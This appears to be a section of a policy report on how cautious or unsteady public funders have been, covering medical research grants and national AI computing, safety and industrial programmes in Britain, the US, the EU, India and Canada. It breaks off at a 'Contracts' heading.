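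Among nearly a million papers from 2010 to 2016, the NIH supported over 60% of those that used ideas 10 to 25 years old, but only about 50% of those that used the newest ideas and about the same share of those that relied entirely on old ones. The NIH seems to prefer ideas that are fairly new but have had time to be tested.

This preference was strong in basic science, such as research on genes and proteins, but very weak in clinical research. The NIH supported papers on new drugs much less often than papers on older ones, perhaps because pharmaceutical companies pay for much of the research on new drugs.

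A funder can appear to favour new ideas because it favours fields where many ideas are new. In a hypothetical example, genetics and surgery each have 100 papers. In genetics, 80 papers use new ideas, and the funder supports 55% of those and 65% of the other 20. In surgery, 20 papers use new ideas, and it supports 25% of those and 35% of the other 80. The funder prefers older ideas in both fields, but across the two fields combined it supports 49 of the 100 papers with new ideas and 41 of the 100 without.

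Packalen and Bhattacharya similarly found that, among papers in the same field and on the same type of idea, the NIH had supported the newest work markedly less often than average.

They also found that the NIH had become more cautious. In the 1990s it supported work on the newest ideas at least as often as work on long-established ones, but by the 2010s it supported such work less often, despite its initiatives to fund more innovative projects. Grant-funded work on a new idea takes time to appear, because scientists have to write a proposal, wait for the decision and do the research before publishing, but this was also true in the 1990s. Applicants may have become more cautious too, and published papers don't show how much of the change came from their choices rather than the NIH's.

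### Experiments with reviewers

Experiments can show how reviewers treat all proposals, including those that are never funded. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 faculty members at Harvard Medical School to judge 150 medical research proposals. Each reviewer received about 15 proposals at random, so they could not choose which to judge. An increase in novelty of one standard deviation lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150, which matters only to proposals near the cut-off. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the penalty fell mainly on the most novel proposals.

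Carson and colleagues found that biomedical scientists have a weak preference for projects on which reviewers disagree. In their main experiment, 313 scientists who had held NIH grants ranked projects four at a time, based on real summaries and invented reviewer scores. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation increased its chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while the same increase in disagreement added only 1.8 points. They therefore gave the average, which the NIH already uses, about ten times as much weight as disagreement.

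The same experiment casts doubt on the belief that scientists give more weight to bad reviews than to good ones. Lowering a middling score to the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as raising it to the best one helped. The finding that tight budgets weaken the preference for projects that reviewers disagree about comes from a second experiment, in which 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. A larger budget did not make them notably more likely to add projects with more disagreement among reviewers.

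No real money depended on these choices, and only 9.2% of the scientists who received an invitation completed the experiments. Scientists with strong views about peer review may have been more likely to take part. The experiments measured what scientists would like a funder to do, so the results are not direct evidence of what the NIH does.

#### Reviewers or panels?

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews the randomised experiments that journals, conferences and funders have run in real peer review. These experiments leave many questions open, especially how funders combine individual judgements into decisions.

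Feliciani and colleagues, including Franzoni, studied this step without an experiment, using ten years of funded and rejected proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same competition. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so the meetings reduced a novel proposal's chances by about 7% to 9%.

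These results suggest that panel discussions can make funding more cautious than the individual reviewers are. They do not fit well with the Harvard results, where reviewers marked novel proposals down individually. The two studies measured novelty differently and at different institutions, so both findings may be correct for the reviewers studied. The Danish results come from a private foundation, so this kind of caution is not limited to governments.

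### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH approved the grant but advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it worked. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

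Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit. The institute chooses scientists rather than projects, supports them for about five years at a time and usually renews the appointment at least once. Its first review is lenient. About 15% of scientists lost their appointment at the first review, compared with 28% at the second. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, and scientists with little to show by then risked losing their funding.

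The study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists, most of whom depended on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators before their appointment, and looked at how each group's work changed afterwards. They estimate that the appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The difference emerged only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the scientists after three years would have missed it.

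Azoulay and colleagues also report that Howard Hughes investigators had 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They take this as a sign of greater risk taking, but it is weak evidence because the investigators also published 39% more papers, which should produce about 39% more flops without any extra risk taking. This comparison is approximate because the two percentages come from different statistical methods. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence, because they worked on newer topics than the prize winners and changed topics more after their appointment.

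The investigators also had more money, and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The institute may be good at spotting people who are about to do their best work. Azoulay and colleagues tried to account for this by matching scientists on their earlier records, but a selection committee may notice qualities that publication lists do not show. The research blog Nintil describes the effect as "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether a programme for a small elite would work on a larger scale.

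Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from long appointments, generous budgets, freedom and prestige together. It suggests that the NIH could get more breakthroughs from its best scientists by funding them differently, but it does not show that NIH reviewers reject risky proposals. The closest evidence for that is that Howard Hughes investigators received worse scores on their NIH grant applications than the prize winners did, although the investigators may have put less effort into applying for grants they did not need.

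### Money set aside for risk

In 2021, the NIH made 106 special awards for high-risk research, worth $329 million over five years. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, this was 1.8% of the amount it awarded in standard grants that year. Standard grants can also support risky work, so the small share does not prove that the NIH avoids risk. But it does mean that nearly all risky projects have to compete with safer ones for the same money.

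The US National Science Foundation's exploratory grants provide the closest evidence of how officials act without reviewers. The programme directors left most of the money unspent. Franzoni and Veugelers, relying on a 2013 evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, attribute this to reluctance to take risks. Testing that explanation would require knowing how many promising requests the directors turned down. Still, if officials hold back when they are free to ignore peer review, it cannot be the only obstacle to risky research.

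### Funders outside the United States

Franzoni and Veugelers also summarise research on public funders in other countries. None of it measures risk directly. Some studies look at whether applicants had published unusual work before, and others at whether a proposal or team combined several disciplines.

| Funder | Unusual feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | Applicant's earlier papers were highly novel | Less likely to win |
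| Swiss National Science Foundation, Sinergia programme | Applicant's earlier papers were novel | More likely to apply, less likely to win |
| French National Research Agency | Applicant's earlier papers were original | More likely to apply, no more likely to win |
| UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | Team combined several disciplines | Less likely to win, but more successful if funded |
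| Australian Research Council | Proposal combined several disciplines | Less likely to win |

The European result is the most surprising, because the European Union set up the council in 2007 specifically to support high-risk research with high potential gains. The penalty was larger for applicants early in their careers, but those at leading institutions escaped it, seemingly because the institution's reputation reassured the panels. Young applicants who were rejected then published work that was less novel, possibly because they were preparing a safer proposal for the next competition. The council has since changed its stated mission to supporting excellent research in general.

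An applicant's earlier papers are an imperfect guide to how risky a new proposal is, since a scientist who has published novel work may propose a safe project. Novel papers also tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to attract citations. A panel that counts citations may therefore reject applicants with novel work without considering risk. Citation counts cannot fully explain the European result, because the penalty also applied to applicants whose work was among the most cited.

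The British and Australian studies provide even less evidence about risk. A panel of specialists in one discipline may give an interdisciplinary proposal a low score because nobody on the panel can judge the parts outside their field. A funder could solve that problem by inviting different experts, without becoming any more willing to accept failure.

### Does the evidence apply to AI?

None of these studies examines AI grants separately. The British research council and the National Science Foundation both fund computer science, but Franzoni and Veugelers report no separate results for it. This research therefore does not test whether public funders turn down AI projects that are riskier but more valuable on average, or whether committees that allocate time on public computers favour safe requests.

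Some of the findings probably carry over to AI, because funders use similar procedures in many subjects. If Danish panels turned down novel medical proposals because their members needed to agree, panels judging AI proposals are likely to do the same. A modest penalty for unusual AI proposals is a reasonable guess, but the medical studies are not enough to estimate its size.

The same delay could do more harm in AI than in medicine because AI changes faster. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the NIH favours ideas that are at least seven years old. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. A funder that waited seven years to support it would have started in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

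On the other hand, many AI experiments take only days or weeks on rented chips. Applicants can get preliminary results far more cheaply than a biologist who needs new equipment or animals, so cautious reviewers have less reason to reject their proposals. This advantage does not extend to ideas that work only in very large models, because a small test may reveal little about them.

AI researchers also have more sources of funding than biomedical researchers do. The NIH provided nearly two-thirds of all public and charitable money for American biomedical research in 2012, so scientists it rejected had few comparable alternatives outside industry. An AI researcher with a bold idea may find a company to pay for it, which makes a public funder's caution less harmful to progress in AI as a whole. But companies will mainly support ideas they can profit from. Losing its most adventurous researchers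 to foreign companies would also set back a government trying to reduce its dependence on those companies.

The evidence is least useful for a national computing centre, which can cost as much as hundreds of research grants. Ministers and officials usually decide whether to build one, so studies of how scientists score each other's proposals reveal little about how governments handle the risks.

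## How cautious has public funding of AI been?

Ministers and officials decide on supercomputers and national AI programmes one at a time, so evidence of their caution has to come from the history of particular programmes. Critics use "cautious" to mean three different things: a small budget, an aversion to risk that leads the government to pass over ambitious projects worth more on average, or an unsteady commitment, where the government announces a project, cancels it and starts again.

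A government can spend a lot on AI while taking little risk. Spending £1 billion on a type of supercomputer that already works elsewhere is less risky than putting £10 million into ten start-ups, most of which will fail. If a later government cancels the supercomputer, the waste has nothing to do with the technology. Officials more willing to take risks would not have saved the project, and they would have needed a bigger budget to buy a bigger machine.

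### Earlier bets and retreats

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. His report, published the next year, argued that the field had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Lighthill supported practical automation and computer models of the brain but saw little value in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. The council then stopped funding most British AI research outside a few universities.

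British spending on AI had been small even before the cuts. The cuts do not clearly show that the council was averse to risk. Lighthill's technical criticism was largely right about the methods of the time, and even a funder indifferent to risk would drop projects it expected to be worth little. But British policy was certainly unsteady. In 1983 the government started the Alvey programme, which combined £200 million of public money with £150 million from companies for research on advanced computing, including AI. The programme had to rebuild a field that the council had allowed to shrink ten years earlier.

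The Alvey programme was partly a response to the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's trade and industry ministry launched in 1982. Over ten years, the ministry spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million, on computers that would reason by applying rules of logic on many processors at once. Its engineers built working machines, but by then ordinary workstations were cheaper and good enough for most customers, and the ministry ended up giving the software away. The project was a bold, steadily funded investment that failed. The steady funding may even have added to the loss, because the project kept to logic while neural networks, which led to today's AI models, revived elsewhere in the mid-1980s.

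The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Progress was slow, and from 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply. The agency turned to faster computers instead, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The initiative was large and bold but less steady than the Japanese project. Some of its research continued after it ended, including work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University.

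### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and smaller companies time on two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws around 5 megawatts. Dawn, in Cambridge, had about 1,024 Intel chips when the AIRR opened in July 2025. Neither had grown by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question. The government will have invested about £350 million in the two by 2030, according to its web page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

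Much more money is due to follow. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of this is for expanding the AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and AI exaflops count calculations of lower precision than most scientific simulations need.

The expansion has started slowly. techUK's *UK AI innovation boost as government invests £36m* describes an upgrade that would make Dawn six times as powerful, using chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Installation was due to begin in spring 2026. In August the government added AMD to the partners listed in *AI Research Resource* (2026), its guidance page for users, but the page still offered only the machines in Bristol and Cambridge.

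Annual spending on the expansion is due to exceed £300 million in 2029, close to a third of the total. Britain must hold its next general election no later than that year, and a new government could easily cut the spending.

The AIRR takes little technical risk, since many other data centres use similar chips, although DSIT plans to reserve some capacity for unproven types of chip and to buy from several suppliers. The AIRR's main weakness so far is its small size. The £2 billion is about £400 million a year, and Amazon's capital spending exceeds that every day, though not all of it is for AI.

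### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Britain's largest project, a supercomputer for all the sciences, is the clearest case of unsteady commitment. In March 2023 the government announced £900 million for the AIRR and an "exascale" machine, capable of at least one exaflop. Many people welcomed the news, according to *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024). By October the plan was an £800 million machine in Edinburgh.

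A new government shelved the Edinburgh exascale supercomputer in August 2024, along with £500 million for the AIRR. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it. DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never budgeted for it. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year.

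Both accounts can be true, because a department may underspend in one year and still lack the money for a computer that takes several years to build. Either way, ministers had presented an unfunded promise as a settled plan, much as their successors did with companies' pledges. Risk aversion does not explain the cancellation, because the public argument was about money and nobody in it claimed that the computer might not work.

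The same government revived the project ten months later, with funding of up to £750 million (*Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, press release, June 2025). DSIT expected the supercomputer to open in 2027. Building work started in June 2026, according to *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, which will run the machine. EPCC expects it to have about 50 times the power of ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer.

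The service is due to start in early 2028, according to EPCC's autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026). The search for a supplier began only at the end of July 2026. The room will have 24 megawatts of power for the computer, nearly five times what Isambard-AI uses.

UKRI, the public research funder, scheduled ARCHER2 to close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement opens. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision inexplicable. DSIT had warned in its roadmap that most public systems were nearing the end of their lives, and had promised steady funding to prevent such a "cliff-edge" in future. Parsons said the delay has at least given scientists time to adapt their programs to the graphics chips the new machine will use.

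### The Sovereign AI Unit

Britain takes more risk with its Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million venture fund for start-ups. Each investment is between £1 million and £10 million, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. Start-ups often fail, so most of these investments may lose money. The fund can still do well if a few succeed, because the state owns shares that can rise in value, which it would not get from a research grant.

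The companies can also receive up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That equals almost eight days' use of the entire machine. Each large award leaves less time for academic researchers until the AIRR expands.

In November 2026 the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a British company developing AI chips. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the funding round at more than £500 million and the company's value at over £5 billion. A £10 million investment would buy less than 0.2% of such a company, giving the state a share in a risky venture but little say in it. The other investors included CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company.

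### Programmes elsewhere

#### The United States

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) depends heavily on gifts. In January 2023 an official task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress had not provided that money when the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a pilot a year later. The NSF relied on existing federal computers and contributions from 25 companies and non-profit groups. Nvidia offered $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million of cloud credits.

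The NSF has since made the arrangement more permanent. In September 2026 it set up an operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier it had launched a programme of regional computing hubs, whose partners include state and local governments.

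In *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, Bennet (2026) reports that the programme will support ten hubs at first. If they shared the $100 million equally, each would get $10 million. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so each hub's share would pay for about 200 to 330 chips.

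Public spending on the NAIRR is tiny compared with the American AI industry. Corporate donations make planning hard, because a company can decide not to renew its gift. The technical risk is low, since researchers mostly get access to machines and models that already work.

#### The European Union

The EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has been steadier than Britain's, buying a series of large machines since its creation in 2018. In August 2026 it awarded a €387.8 million contract for the next one, LUMI-AI (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*).

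The EU's plans for "gigafactories" are far more ambitious. It hopes to seed four or five AI data centres, each with about 100,000 chips, as part of a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for them, roughly the cost of five such clusters on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. Companies already operate clusters of this size, so the technical risk is moderate, but the commercial risk is greater because the owners would have to find enough customers while paying about twice as much for electricity as American competitors.

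#### India

India's government has put about ₹10,000 crore (100 billion rupees, or $1.14 billion) into the IndiaAI Mission, according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). The mission subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from private data centres in India, rather than funding one large supercomputer. The government aimed for 10,000 chips and had more than 38,000 available by late 2025, at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour.

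Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, warn that India may acquire the inputs for AI without much control over the results. In their model, data and computing power multiply each other's effect, so extra computing adds four times as much to India's control over models if its data capacity is 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, as it does if that capacity is 0.2. They assume this relationship rather than measure it, but it is a reasonable warning against judging a programme by its chips alone. They also find that India lacks a coordinated way to update models and correct their biases after release.

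#### Canada

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion (about $1.4 billion) over five years for what became its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centre projects, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian model developer Cohere for capacity in a new data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

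In its next budget, in November 2025, the government announced C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but it had already set aside C$800 million of that. Canada's policy has been fairly steady, though the government was quicker to support a company than to build a public machine.

### Compared with one frontier cluster

The largest private clusters are far larger than any public machine now running. The table uses Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for the European plans and for Colossus 2, the data centre where SpaceX develops its Grok models.

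| Machine or programme | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn, before its upgrade | about 1,024 | Running |
| Isambard-AI | about 5,448 | Running |
| IndiaAI Mission | more than 38,000, at many sites | Available to rent |
| One EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | Planned |
| OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | about 100,000 in December 2025 | Running |
| Colossus 2 | about 550,000 | Running, with plans for a million |

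A cluster of 100,000 chips could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in 20 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in less than four. These figures treat all chips as equal, but the private clusters have newer ones, so the real gap is wider.

Britain's expansion would not close this gap. Providing 420 AI exaflops would take about 130,000 chips of the same average speed as the AIRR's original ones. In 2030 the AIRR would therefore be about as powerful as Abilene was in December 2025, or probably less powerful, since Abilene's chips are faster. DSIT expected demand for computing at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, while the AIRR would grow 20-fold.

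A government does not need to match Colossus 2 to do useful research, and frontier developers also use their clusters to serve millions of customers. But a government with £2 billion could not build a leading cluster even if it ignored risk. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a fixed budget falls further behind each year.

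### The academic compute gap

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities also increased their chip purchases during those years, but companies increased theirs much faster.

Academic models fell behind too. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that the average AI model from industry was 29 times as large as the average academic one in 2021, and that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Higher pay would have attracted many of them anyway, so the figures do not show how many left academia because they lacked chips.

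A typical academic has access to far less computing power than Isambard-AI provides. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight chips at a time, and only about a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond. But DSIT describes a similar problem in Britain, where demand for public machines routinely exceeds the time available and some researchers limit their ambitions.

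The shortage extends beyond AI. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a study the NSF commissioned, finds that hardware costs and the number of scientists who rely on shared computing are both rising faster than public investment.

Much good AI research needs few chips. A university can study an open-weight model that a company has already trained, or test a new method on a small one. Academics are at the greatest disadvantage when they want to study behaviour that appears only in the largest models, or how a change in training would affect such a model. They then have to ask a company for access or leave the research to its staff.

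### Public money for AI safety

AI safety research suits public funding because a company that pays for it bears the whole cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Governments have spent modestly on it. Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and in October 2026 the chancellor promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The additional money is about a sixth of the budget for the Edinburgh supercomputer.

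Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. In 2023 the NSF offered $20 million for research on safe machine-learning systems, part of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 the British institute opened a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

These budgets are clearly small, but it is much harder to say whether funders avoid risk within them because, as with most research grants, nobody has published a comparison of the accepted and rejected proposals for safety work. The British institute has at least had steady support through two changes of prime minister and under both main parties.

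Companies also contribute to public safety research in ways that complicate its independence. The October package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using AI models, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than that to provide. The laboratory gets access to very capable models, but if it later had to report that one of them made biological attacks easier, it would be criticising a major supporter.

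### Agencies designed for risk

DARPA tries to avoid the caution of review panels by relying on individual judgement. Its programme managers usually serve three to five years, choose projects themselves and can stop failing ones. Because they soon leave, they have less reason to protect a career at the agency. Freedom to choose projects may not be enough to overcome caution, since NSF programme directors left most of their money for exploratory grants unspent. DARPA also recruits people specifically to run ambitious projects.

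DARPA sometimes pays for results instead of proposals. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, systems competed to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Such prizes let a team with an unusual idea win without first persuading a panel, which is the advantage of judging finished work in Gross and Bergstrom's model. But teams have to do the work before they know whether they will win. DARPA eased this problem by paying some small companies to take part.

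Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which opened in 2023 with £800 million for its first few years, copies much of this design. The law that created it lets it give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure and prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. Parliament tried to address both risk aversion and unsteady commitment, but a minister can still cut the agency's budget.

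Britain is willing to take scientific risks with public money, but mostly with small amounts. Two of ARIA's early programmes concern AI. A £42 million programme is looking for ways to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper, and a £59 million programme set out to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Many researchers doubt that such guarantees are possible for systems acting in the real world, so a review panel might well have rejected that programme. Together, the two programmes cost less than a seventh as much as the Edinburgh supercomputer.

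### Bolder bets on companies

Governments have been much less cautious in funding chip companies. By late 2025 Japan had promised about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $18 billion) to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make some of the world's most advanced chips. Rapidus was not yet producing chips commercially, and Japanese manufacturers were many years behind the technology it planned to use. The support includes subsidies and share purchases, and is more than six times what Britain plans to spend on all public computing by 2030.

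In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It used grants it had already awarded but not yet paid, so the deal required no new money. Intel would have received much of that money anyway, but taxpayers now gain or lose with its share price.

The American government has continued to buy into companies, taking stakes in nine developers of quantum computers in 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. OpenAI has reportedly suggested giving the government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Those talks were at an early stage in July, and a deal might need Congress's approval. Taxpayers would risk little money because the shares would be a gift, but the government would profit from the success of a company whose models it tests and can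 restrict.

France went further and took over a whole company, returning Bull, which will build LUMI-AI, to state ownership (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The Gulf states are making the largest investments. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and that Saudi Arabia plans to put more than $100 billion into its state-backed company HUMAIN.

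#### Loans and guarantees

A government can also lend to a company or guarantee its debts. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion to Constellation, an electricity company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The loan therefore helps supply power to one of the world's richest companies, though Microsoft's contract makes repayment more likely.

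Guarantees can make a large risk look cheap. If a government guarantees a £1 billion loan with a 10% chance of default, and expects to recover half the money if it does default, the expected cost is 0.1 × £500 million = £50 million, the same as a grant of that size. But the guarantee has a 90% chance of costing nothing, and the minister can announce £1 billion of support at once.

The state usually bears the loss without sharing the gain. The US government guaranteed $535 million of loans to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011. Under a related programme it lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan with interest in 2013. Taxpayers lost most of the Solyndra money and did not share in Tesla's later growth. Buying shares lets the state share in a company's growth, but it can then lose everything it invested.

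Some public funding is also less bold than it seems. Germany promised Intel about €10 billion for chip factories in Magdeburg but tied payment to construction, so it kept the money when Intel abandoned the project in July 2025.

### Do the two attitudes have one cause?

Politicians and officials could be cautious about research and bold about companies because of the rewards they face. A minister can open a chip factory and point to the jobs, while any discovery from a research grant may take decades, and the scientist gets the credit. Slattery's finding that American governors facing re-election were willing to pay more for a factory fits this explanation.

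Accounting rules have a similar effect. Since October 2024 the British government has used a measure of debt that subtracts the loans and shares it owns but not its buildings and equipment. If it borrows £100 million to buy shares in a chip company, this measure rises only if the shares lose value. If it spends the same amount on a supercomputer, the measure rises by £100 million. A chancellor near the limit would therefore find the shares easier to afford, regardless of which was worth more to the country.

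But the two kinds of decision also differ in ways unrelated to credit. Scientists on review panels score most research proposals, whereas a few ministers can choose a company without anyone else's agreement. Governments also support chipmakers as insurance against losing foreign supplies. Japan might sensibly accept a loss on Rapidus in normal years if the factory would be invaluable during a blockade of Taiwan. And public money often follows private investors, as it did with Fractile, so ministers can share the blame if the company fails.

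The Edinburgh supercomputer does not fit the simple version of the theory either. A national supercomputer is as visible as a factory, and ministers of both parties were eager to announce it but found it hard to keep paying for it. The rewards ministers get for announcements may therefore explain unsteady commitment better than they explain caution about research.

### Does public caution make researchers dependent on companies?

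Researchers often turn to companies because public machines are too small or too busy. They do so most directly through the NAIRR, which offers credits donated by companies. A student who learns to work on Microsoft's cloud with free credits will find it easier to keep using it than to switch when the credits run out. The company can also decide which services to offer, and it may learn early about promising work.

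The size of public budgets explains most of this dependence on companies. If the NSF refused all donations but kept the same budget, American researchers would have less computing and would depend on companies just as much for access to frontier models. Funders' attitude to risk probably matters less, since renting ordinary chips for more researchers is one of the safest ways a government can spend money. Funders' caution may still lead some scientists to take unusual ideas to companies after failing to win grants.

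Publicly owned supercomputers don't remove the dependence either. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's chips, and a government that expanded it twentyfold could end up buying many more of them. But public ownership lets the British government decide how researchers use the machine. It can give time to its own safety institute, or to a scientist whose results might embarrass Nvidia, without asking Nvidia.

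Unsteady public commitment creates dependence on companies even when the money exists. Until early 2028, scientists who used ARCHER2 will have to use smaller public systems, postpone their work, or rent from a cloud company. Those who rent may adapt their programs to the company's tools.

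## What can a government do to limit dependence, and what would it risk?

Renting from a cloud company may suit many of the scientists who lose access to ARCHER2, and a government could rent most of its computing too. Every way of limiting dependence means spending money, waiting longer or accepting lower quality, so a government has to decide which uses of AI justify these drawbacks.

### The case for accepting dependence

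Companies usually build faster than governments. OpenAI's data centre at Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that in the same month the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its gigafactories. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, but the EU invited bids only on 30 July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the winners were expected to start operating within 18 months of being selected in early 2027. Even on that schedule, Europeans would wait until the second half of 2028, about three years after Abilene received its first chips. Abilene is one of the fastest private projects, and Loughton shows that others stall. But a country that rents computing capacity can use whichever data centres are ready.

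Companies also bear the losses when a project fails. Microsoft's exit from Loughton was a problem for Nscale and its investors, and taxpayers did not have to find another tenant. If a government had built the site itself, it would have owned a data centre that had no electricity.

Owning chips is risky because they age quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace them every four years. Suppose each year's new chips provide 40% more computing for the same money. After four years, a customer who rents could get 3.8 times as much computing for the original price (1.4⁴), while a government that bought its chips would still have the original amount. The government would also need new funding to replace them, and the finance minister by then might never have supported the project.

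A data centre at home does not protect a country from every interruption. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

A Tony Blair Institute report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski argues that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI available to them, not by failing to build their own. The institute's funders include technology companies that would benefit if countries followed this advice, but using available AI is sensible for most schools, offices and small businesses. Waiting years for a national system would harm them more than losing access to a foreign one for a few weeks.

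The argument is weaker for services that people cannot do without. A company bears the loss from a failed data centre, but most of the harm from a cut-off falls on its customers. The price of a foreign service therefore does not include the risk of a cut-off, which the government has to estimate itself. The options below reduce that risk and are listed roughly in order of cost.

### Publishing and auditing pledges

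A government can start by checking what companies have promised. It could publish a register, updated every few months, that separates new money from old and equipment from running costs. For each site, the register would show who owns the land, whether the project has planning permission and a grid connection, and whether a customer has signed a contract.

This would cost very little, because outsiders already do some of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates the progress of the largest data centres, partly from satellite images, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues used its estimates in their model. The *Guardian* checked Loughton with only a reporter and the land records.

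However, a register would not force companies to build data centres. Ministers who want to announce a large total during a state visit also have little reason to create a register. An independent auditor would be more likely to keep it accurate than the department that negotiated the pledges.

### Contracts

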